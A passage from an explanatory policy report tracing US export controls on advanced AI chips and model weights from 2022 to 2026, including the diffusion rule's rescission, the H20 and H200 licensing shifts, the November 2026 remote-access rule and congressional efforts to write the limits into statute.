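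The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, so the 2023 rule made Nvidia cut performance much more than the 2022 rule had. But the new formulas left out memory and connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 plenty of both. This made it more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP, because a chip producing an answer often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 needed no licence until 2025, when the government restricted it and later allowed sales again under licence.

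Judging by Nvidia's sales, the second threshold seems to have had more effect than the first. China had at times provided as much as a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by the quarter ending in January 2024. Part of the fall came from rapid growth elsewhere, but Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* also reported that data-centre sales to China had declined significantly and attributed this to the licensing requirements.

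### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the equipment controls

The 2022 equipment controls had a different weakness because the United States imposed them alone. American companies supply many of the machines in a chip plant, but Chinese plants also need machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products would replace American ones, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone.

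The Biden administration spent the following months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms, and Japan and the Netherlands each imposed controls under their own export laws. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from July 2023. From September the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon through a thin layer of water. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by withholding a licence since 2019. Neither country's new rules named China as their target.

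The American and Dutch controls did not match at first. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines if they contained American parts and were bound for advanced Chinese plants. Almost a year later the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to those models, so ASML applied to the Dutch government rather than Washington. The allies kept control over their own companies' licences by adopting restrictions close to the American ones.

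### Memory and foreign-made equipment

By late 2024 BIS was paying more attention to China's efforts to make its own AI chips and the machines to produce them. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), released on 2 December, described Chinese spending on semiconductor research, additional plants and domestic toolmakers. The new controls therefore covered more of the inputs a Chinese manufacturer would need.

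One of these was high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. The earlier rules limited finished chips but did not specifically control this memory as a separate component, so a Chinese company that made a competitive processor could still buy foreign memory for it. The new rule also applied to foreign-made memory subject to the foreign direct product rule, which was essential because two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS created an exception for certain exports involving American or allied-owned companies operating in the restricted countries.

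BIS also controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, as Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) explains. BIS clarified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, falls under the same controls as the program. A Chinese chip designer with an installed copy of controlled American software might therefore be unable to renew it without an export licence.

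Two new foreign direct product rules extended the equipment controls abroad. One covered specified machines bound for China and other embargoed countries. The other covered a wider range of equipment when certain companies on the Entity List were involved. Both could apply to a foreign machine because it contained a chip made with American technology. Since almost any modern machine contains chips, and most chip plants use American tools, few toolmakers could avoid the rules by removing American parts. BIS exempted the specified machines when they were exported from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls it considered adequate.

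At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip plants and equipment makers. It applied the stricter rule on foreign-made equipment to nine of them and to seven already listed. Companies had to comply with most of the new equipment and memory controls by 31 December. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

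### The duty on chip foundries

A performance threshold works only if the company making a chip knows how fast the chip will be. Nvidia knows this about its own products, but a foundry, which manufactures chips other companies design, may have to rely on its customer's word.

In October 2023 BIS told foundries that if a product contained high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, they should suspect that it needed a licence and investigate further. But BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order dies just below 50 billion transistors and have another company package them into a product that exceeded the limits. The foundry might not see the finished product, and its contract might prevent it from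 analysing the design file. Even with the file, it could struggle to calculate the chip's performance.

The January 2025 rule dealt with this by reversing the starting assumption. When a foundry or packaging company exported certain advanced processors, it had to treat them as restricted AI chips and obtain a licence for any destination in the world, unless it could show that an exception applied. BIS provided three ways to do so:

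- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved.
- The designer meets criteria in the rule that make it an authorised designer.
- A trusted company packages the chip and confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.

The rule also required more checks and reports on newer customers. Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies could verify transistor counts and manufacturing generation, so BIS preferred these to claims about performance. Under the earlier rules, a customer's false statement could be enough to get a chip made. The new rule gave the foundry a reason to refuse an order until it had better evidence.

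### What a numerical limit gains and loses

BIS twice set a threshold, and each time Nvidia designed a chip to fit just below it, first the A800 and then the H20. Both chips were lawful, so they are evidence of a weakness in the rules, not of poor enforcement. The 50-billion-transistor warning created a similar opportunity for companies willing to deceive a foundry.

Because the threshold is a number, a seller can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications and know before a sale whether it needs a licence. BIS does not have to prove that a particular buyer would misuse the chip, and the threshold automatically covers chips that do not exist yet. Nvidia could plan around a clear limit, whereas a ban on chips "useful for training advanced AI" would have left it and BIS arguing over every chip.

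But because the limits are so clear, chip designers also know exactly what to change to avoid them. The numbers are also an imperfect measure of the ability that officials care about. The 2022 threshold gave too much weight to connection speed, while the 2023 formulas ignored memory. As chips improve, a fixed limit gradually covers ordinary products. BIS exempted slower gaming chips in 2023 partly to prevent this, but the exemption depends on what a chip was designed or marketed for, which is harder to measure than its speed.

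BIS responded by supplementing its numerical limits with official discretion. The notice tier let officials examine chips close to the licensing limit before export, and the foundry rule relied partly on lists of trusted companies. These changes made it less attractive to redesign chips to stay under the limits, but they also made the controls more complicated and less predictable for sellers.

BIS could replace the first chip threshold after only a year because ECRA let it amend its own regulations. A frontier safety rule that used a training threshold would create the same incentive to redesign around it, but legislators would have to pass another law to change a threshold fixed in statute.

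## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

Until 2025, the chip controls applied to China, other embargoed countries and some places through which chips might reach them. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to send AI chips to any country and, for the first time, to send the weights of certain AI models abroad.

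The earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. With the new rule, BIS wanted companies to build the large clusters that train the most advanced models only where the risk of diversion was fairly low, and to store those models' weights abroad only under strict security.

The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, or with some of the security standards until January 2026. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to study the new global requirements it was placing on a fast-moving industry, whereas in October 2022 it had given chip sellers two weeks to comply.

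### Three groups of countries

The worldwide licence requirement applied to the same data-centre chips that already needed a licence for China. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for these chips to cover every destination. The effect on a buyer depended on the buyer's location and on where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

| Group | Members | Treatment of AI chips |
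|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence if the buyer makes certain promises |
| Capped | All other countries, such as Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licence, which BIS would normally grant up to a limit |
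| Embargoed | Group D:5, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse, as before |

BIS chose the 18 favoured allies and partners because their governments had measures to stop diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Buyers there could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization if they promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A buyer whose parent company was from outside the group, such as the German subsidiary of an Indian company, could not use the exception.

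### The country cap in chips

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The rule's cap was equal to roughly 50,000 H100s per country over three years. BIS would presume approval until licensed sales reached that total and refuse applications afterwards. India and Iceland had the same cap. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double the cap, or almost 100,000 H100s. Because BIS counted computing performance rather than chips, a country that bought faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer.

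People often described the figure as a limit on all the AI chips a country could have, but several kinds of shipment did not count towards it:

- **Small orders:** each buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The chips had to come directly from the exporter and not through a distributor.
- **Manufacturing:** an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing let private companies receive chips in order to develop, produce or store such products. A factory in Mexico could build servers with them, for example, but could not use them to train a model.
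- **Authorised data centres:** companies that BIS had approved in advance had separate limits.

The third route was potentially the largest. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company whose purchases under ordinary licences use up part of its host country's allocation. Once BIS authorises the company, its purchases count only against its own limit.

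### Universal and national authorisations

A company headquartered in the United States or another favoured country could apply for a "universal" authorisation. This would let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group without a licence for each shipment. In return, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

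An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in India.

A "national" authorisation covered one company in one country, and companies from the capped countries could also apply for it. Its limit was to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep an authorised company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

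A single authorised company could therefore have held more than six times as many H100s as all the unauthorised buyers in its country combined could have obtained under the licensing cap. The rule favoured large data-centre companies willing to accept extensive American conditions. Companies had to meet the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services, vet staff with unescorted access, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Their server rooms could not have windows. They also had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year.

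The scheme would have burdened American cloud companies by letting the government tell them, for the first time, how to divide their computing power among countries. But it would also have given them an advantage over local competitors in capped countries. An American company could use one universal authorisation for most of the world, while those competitors needed a separate one for each country in which they operated.

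### The control on model weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS gave two reasons for controlling weights as well as chips. Someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. A thief can also copy weights instantly to anywhere in the world, so a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model.

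Above the threshold, the control still exempted models whose weights the developer had published, along with versions of them modified through only limited further training. It also exempted closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training them had taken less computation than matching the best published model would. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need no licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would want to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

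This made the threshold rise automatically as open models improved, which avoided one weakness of a fixed threshold. But the control would have covered fewer models as the best open ones caught up with the closed ones.

Suppose an American developer had trained a closed model above both limits. The rule would have treated its main choices as follows:

| Developer's action | Requirement under the rule |
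|---|---|
| Train the model in Texas | None |
| Release it without safety tests | None |
| Sell access to it over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | None |
| Let a foreign permanent employee in California work with the weights | None |
| Store the weights in its own data centre in Germany or India | No licence, but strict security standards |
| Train a similar model in its authorised data centre in Brazil | Permission from BIS |
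| Give the weights to an Indian company | Licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

The security standards required the developer to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the developer could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface on that connection.

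The table shows that, oddly, the developer could publish the weights to the entire world but could not give them to one company in India. BIS defended the exemption for published models by arguing that they were less powerful than the best closed ones and that they benefited small companies and safety researchers. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and said it would keep monitoring the risks.

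The rule also applied to foreign developers. If a Swiss company used American-controlled chips to train a closed model above the threshold in Switzerland, US export law would cover the weights, and the company might need an American licence to send them to a customer elsewhere. American cloud companies also had to be careful about customers at home. If the US subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured group wanted to train such a model, BIS treated this as a warning sign that the weights might leave the country illegally.

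The control on model weights was thus the first round of chip controls to place duties on frontier developers as developers, although the duties were light. A company that kept its weights in the United States could have carried on almost as before. The rule did not require developers to study their models or develop safety measures, though BIS argued that slowing the spread of weights would allow time to do both for each generation of models.

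### The cases for and against

In the rule's text, BIS argued that a list of dangerous destinations would always leave gaps, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It said a worldwide requirement would let the government see where large numbers of chips were going. The requirement would also give the government bargaining power, because foreign companies and governments could obtain more chips by improving their security. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

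BIS also maintained that the rule would barely affect ordinary trade. It expected companies to file about 800 additional submissions, compared with the 1,700 extra licence applications it had predicted for the October 2022 controls. The claim is plausible for small buyers, since few of them need 1,700 H100s a year. The number of submissions is a poor measure of the effect on the largest buyers and sellers, which might file few applications but would have to plan their data centres around the limits.

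Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company had a commercial interest, because the caps limited its sales across most of the world, not just in China. Oracle, an American cloud company, also objected. It had customers and data centres in many countries, and the limits of 50%, 25% and 7% would have restricted where it could expand.

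Several friendly governments were unhappy to be in the middle group, and Morrison Foerster describes protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. The favoured list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. It left out Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO. A Polish company could still buy chips, but a large order, unlike the same order from a German company, would have depended on Washington's approval and on how much of Poland's allocation other buyers had already used.

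An ally can have weak export enforcement, so this complaint does not rebut BIS's argument about diversion. But the cap was a crude response to that problem because it was the same for every country in the group, regardless of size or record. BIS left better terms to later negotiations with each government.

The new leadership of BIS adopted much of the industry's case, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. The rule's text partly supports the charge of complexity. To work out what it could buy, a company in a capped country had to consider two licence exceptions, two kinds of authorisation, a national allocation shared with other buyers, and a corporate limit that changed every quarter.

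### From May 2025 to November 2026

The government rescinded the rule 18 months after many headlines reported, in May 2025, that it had done so. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. It planned to issue a formal rescission and a replacement. The department wrote in one version of the press release that it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one.

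The rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress, which can vote to reject it.

The Commerce Department replied that it had only taken a first step and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. The GAO rejected this in its 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that a blanket refusal to enforce it changed companies' rights and obligations. It therefore concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. But the GAO accepted that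 the planned rescission was not yet final and so not ready for review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not submitted the announcement or indicated whether it would.

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to carry out the administration's AI plan, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official description said the project would rescind parts of the diffusion rule and introduce a more streamlined system. BIS withdrew the final rule on 13 March.

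On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the diffusion rule's other changes, including the weights control, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two provisions: the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception for factories and warehouses, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The second brings foreign-made AI chips under US export law wherever they are going, but the seller needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that destination, customer or use. BIS can therefore extend the controls to a new country without first extending its jurisdiction.

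### Why the rule failed

The simplest explanation for the rescission is the change of administration. BIS issued the rule in President Biden's last week and set the main compliance date almost four months into President Trump's term. The new administration, which had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, could abandon the rule before any company had to comply and without a vote in Congress. On this view, the rule's contents made little difference, and the administration might also have abandoned a version that spared allies.

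But the Trump administration kept its predecessor's performance thresholds for China. It also kept the foundry rule, which BIS had issued in the same month as the diffusion rule, and tightened it in November 2026. The change of administration explains why the diffusion rule was easy to remove, but not why officials removed it and kept the foundry rule.

The new leadership was still willing to assert worldwide controls when the product came from a Chinese company. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov.

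The diffusion rule's contents therefore probably contributed to its rescission. The rule limited Nvidia's sales in friendly markets and restricted where American cloud companies could put their chips, while its benefit to national security was less direct than that of a ban on sales to China. The burden on friendly countries may not have been decisive by itself, because in November 2026 BIS placed a licence requirement on Singapore, Brazil and three other countries but largely spared American companies' data centres there. This suggests that the administration found burdens on American companies harder to accept than burdens on foreign partners.

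It is less clear whether the control on model weights contributed to the rule's failure. The control was one part of a rule that the administration disliked for other reasons, and BIS never put it into practice, so the May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule is weak evidence that duties on developers were unacceptable. The final rescission is slightly stronger evidence, because by then BIS was choosing which parts of the rule to keep, and it kept two provisions on chips but not the one on models.

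## How the controls were loosened and tightened from 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips bound for China. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it repeatedly changed how it applied that requirement, and Congress voted on none of the changes. ECRA doesn't specify any chip, threshold or country, so an administration can move from a near-ban to case-by-case approval without Congress amending the statute. Such a rule lasts as long as the executive wants to keep it or others can deter the executive from changing it.

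| Date | Change | Effect on sales to China | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Letter to Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | Licences for the H20, with 15% of sales for the government | Looser | Individual licences and an unpublished deal |
| December 2025 | Decision to allow the H200, with a 25% share | Looser | Presidential announcement |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Looser | Final rule |
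| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies | Tighter | Interim final rule |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. The H20 was below the October 2023 limits, and BIS did not change the formulas. Instead the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two, features that the 2023 formulas had left out.

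Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other customers for it. The company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The charge it recorded in the quarter that ended on 27 April was smaller, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its equivalent chip, the MI308.

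The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

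The revenue share had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The companies' agreement to pay would be a weak defence, because they needed the licences and were hardly free to refuse the condition. In late August Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment, and that the government's request for a share could expose the company to lawsuits.

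Washington's permission to sell the H20 led to few sales because Beijing did not want the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 and then discouraged local companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, so the US government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

### Rare earths and the truce of late 2025

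The magnets Lutnick mentioned contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for cars, missiles and some chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe soon ran short and stopped production lines.

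Washington responded with export controls of its own. In late May, BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip design software, including Cadence, telling them to stop unlicensed sales to China. It withdrew those restrictions in early July, after the two governments agreed in London to ease the flow of rare earths. These is-informed letters suit this kind of bargaining because BIS can send them without notice and cancel them quickly.

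The same pattern returned on a larger scale in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under the controls. Ten days later China announced export licence requirements for five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value. It also adopted its own version of the American foreign direct product rule, covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

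Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October measures for a year, along with its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the April licensing system. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the ownership rule for a year. BIS has since extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, so the rule has been in force for only about six weeks. Because the extension is short, the United States can still use the rule in the next round of talks.

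Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a trade deal, but it is harder to tell how far the truce explains the decision on the H200. The evidence for a link is mainly that the decision came less than six weeks after the meeting, along with President Trump's remark that Xi had responded positively. The published terms of the truce did not mention the chip. Other arguments may also have influenced the decision. Nvidia had lobbied for access to China all year, and some officials argued that Chinese developers who kept buying American chips would be slower to move to Huawei's.

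China has also begun to control exports of AI itself. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public. The American control on model weights, which BIS was about to remove, had similar gaps for published models and online access. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but a licence requirement would also give Beijing more to bargain with.

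### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25%. He excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and its planned successor. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the day it was published.

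The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is far above both limits.

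A seller who wants case-by-case review must also make a series of certifications:

- American customers have enough of the product, and the sale will not delay any of their orders or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or greater sophistication meant for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those for use in the United States, counted from its first commercial sale there.
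- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and nobody on the Entity List is involved or will have remote access.
- The buyer screens its customers, and the seller gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
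- The seller describes the physical security of the site.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' performance.

The cap on volume is half of a chip's past sales to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to them since the product's launch, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Designing another chip only for China, like the A800 or H20, would be pointless because it would have no American sales and its cap would be zero. BIS had also described the new policy as applying to chips already on sale in the United States.

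The condition on weights is unusual because it applies to a model inside China after training, but it does not depend on what the model can do. This condition would not stop a Chinese company from training a system with dangerous abilities on licensed H200s and giving the weights to anyone named in the licence application.

The government's 25% share comes from a tariff rather than from the rule. President Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the new review policy covers only exports from the United States, so a seller has to bring them into the country for testing before sending them on to China. The government can collect its share when they arrive. This looks like an attempt to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes by taxing the import, although the chips enter the United States only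 because another rule requires it.

The rule's strictness in practice depends on decisions that outsiders mostly cannot see. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve nearly every application or hardly any. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. A seller using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year.

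In April 2025 the government treated the H20 as too risky to sell without a licence. Nine months later it opened the way to sales of a chip with more than six times the TPP. China's military ambitions had not shrunk, and the new rule still referred to maintaining American technological superiority. BIS again relied on the ECRA exemption from prior notice and comment, which had let it impose controls quickly in 2022 and makes it equally easy to relax them.

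### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The January rule required information about Chinese buyers' remote users, but it did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries. BIS had known about this gap since at least 2023.

The new rule closes much of this gap by regulating the movement of chips according to how a data centre will use them. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs the licence itself.

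"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, whereas a frontier project uses tens of thousands or more. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several of their sites, because the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, since chips in different places exchange data slowly, but it could work well enough for running existing models.

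BIS reviews applications for these data centres case by case. Combined with the January policy, this produces some odd results. Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants the use of 2,000 H200s:

| Route | How BIS reviews the licence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia ships them from the United States to the company's own site in Beijing | Case by case, if Nvidia meets the January conditions |
| Nvidia ships them to the company's subsidiary in Germany | Presumption of denial, which the January rule left in place |
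| Nvidia ships them to a German-owned data centre, which rents them to the company | Case by case, under the November rule |

On paper, the company has a better chance of getting the chips in Beijing than through its subsidiary in Germany, even though an allied government could inspect them there. BIS had good reason to worry about subsidiaries in 2023, when direct sales to China were almost impossible. The stricter treatment of subsidiaries has made less sense since January 2026.

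The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to large Chinese internet companies, whose shopping and video services rely on them. But the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models, so the exemption works only if data centres know what their customers are running.

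#### Five more countries and an exclusion for American companies

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. By removing the diffusion rule, BIS also restored the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

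According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent depends on monthly reports. The exclusion lets an American cloud company keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence for the same chips. It covers only the new country requirement, so an American company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers still needs a licence under the data-centre control.

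BIS also put pressure on governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system. The new rule relies more on the threat of punishment than the diffusion rule did, which had offered countries more chips in exchange for better security.

#### The deadline, and what companies did before it

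Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, so some operators will have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the rule.

Data centres could rely on BIS's earlier advice about remote access when they signed contracts with Chinese customers. But Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments involving Chinese users. If BIS acted on those assertions, a company might face trouble over business it had reason to think lawful. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to legal action (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Informal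 agency advice is even less durable than a regulation, but companies may invest just as much on the strength of it.

### Huang's resignation and the timing of the rule

NVIDIA's board announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. BIS released the remote-access rule four days later. Stan reported that Huang had admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that his departure increased concern that Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips by renting computing power in Southeast Asia.

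Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents, since officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages in four days. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a long-expected measure that could help the department answer its critics. The scandal seems to have made further delay embarrassing.

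BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Perhaps BIS, or the Commerce Department above it, was reluctant and other parts of the administration overruled it. Whatever the reason, the episode shows that the agency with the legal power to issue chip controls does not necessarily decide when to use that power.

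Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 30 November, after a brief absence. Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that the company was adding to its compliance work just before he was due to appear in Congress. Two House committees interviewed him on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee called him to appear on 3 December. By then, the committees were considering taking some of these decisions away from the executive branch.

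### Attempts to put the limits into statute

Congress can make a chip control harder to undo by writing it into a statute, which a president cannot revoke alone. Since 2025, members have mostly tried to do this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one provision can reject it only by vetoing the whole bill. Nvidia and the White House can still get a provision removed before the final vote.

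This happened to the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed. It would have required chip companies to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December after Nvidia and the administration opposed it. A month later, BIS's H200 rule adopted a similar principle in its conditions on American supply. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries the senator's own account, presents this as a success for the bill. However, BIS can drop the principle whenever it likes because it is in a regulation.

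In January 2026 the House advanced two bills that went further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an AI OVERWATCH Act that would have let Congress review and block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms exports. The full House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. It would amend ECRA to give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. BIS issued the November rule without that power by regulating the chips that go to data centres rather than the rental itself, but an explicit power would make the policy easier to defend in court. The bill had not become law when the rule took effect.

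Banks's Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act stays closer to the administration's policy. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. The Commerce Department could license less advanced chips only after certifying to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give barred parties remote access, and it could not issue blanket approvals. Banks's summary of the bill does not mention a congressional veto over particular sales. H200 sales could continue under the bill, with more paperwork and scrutiny.

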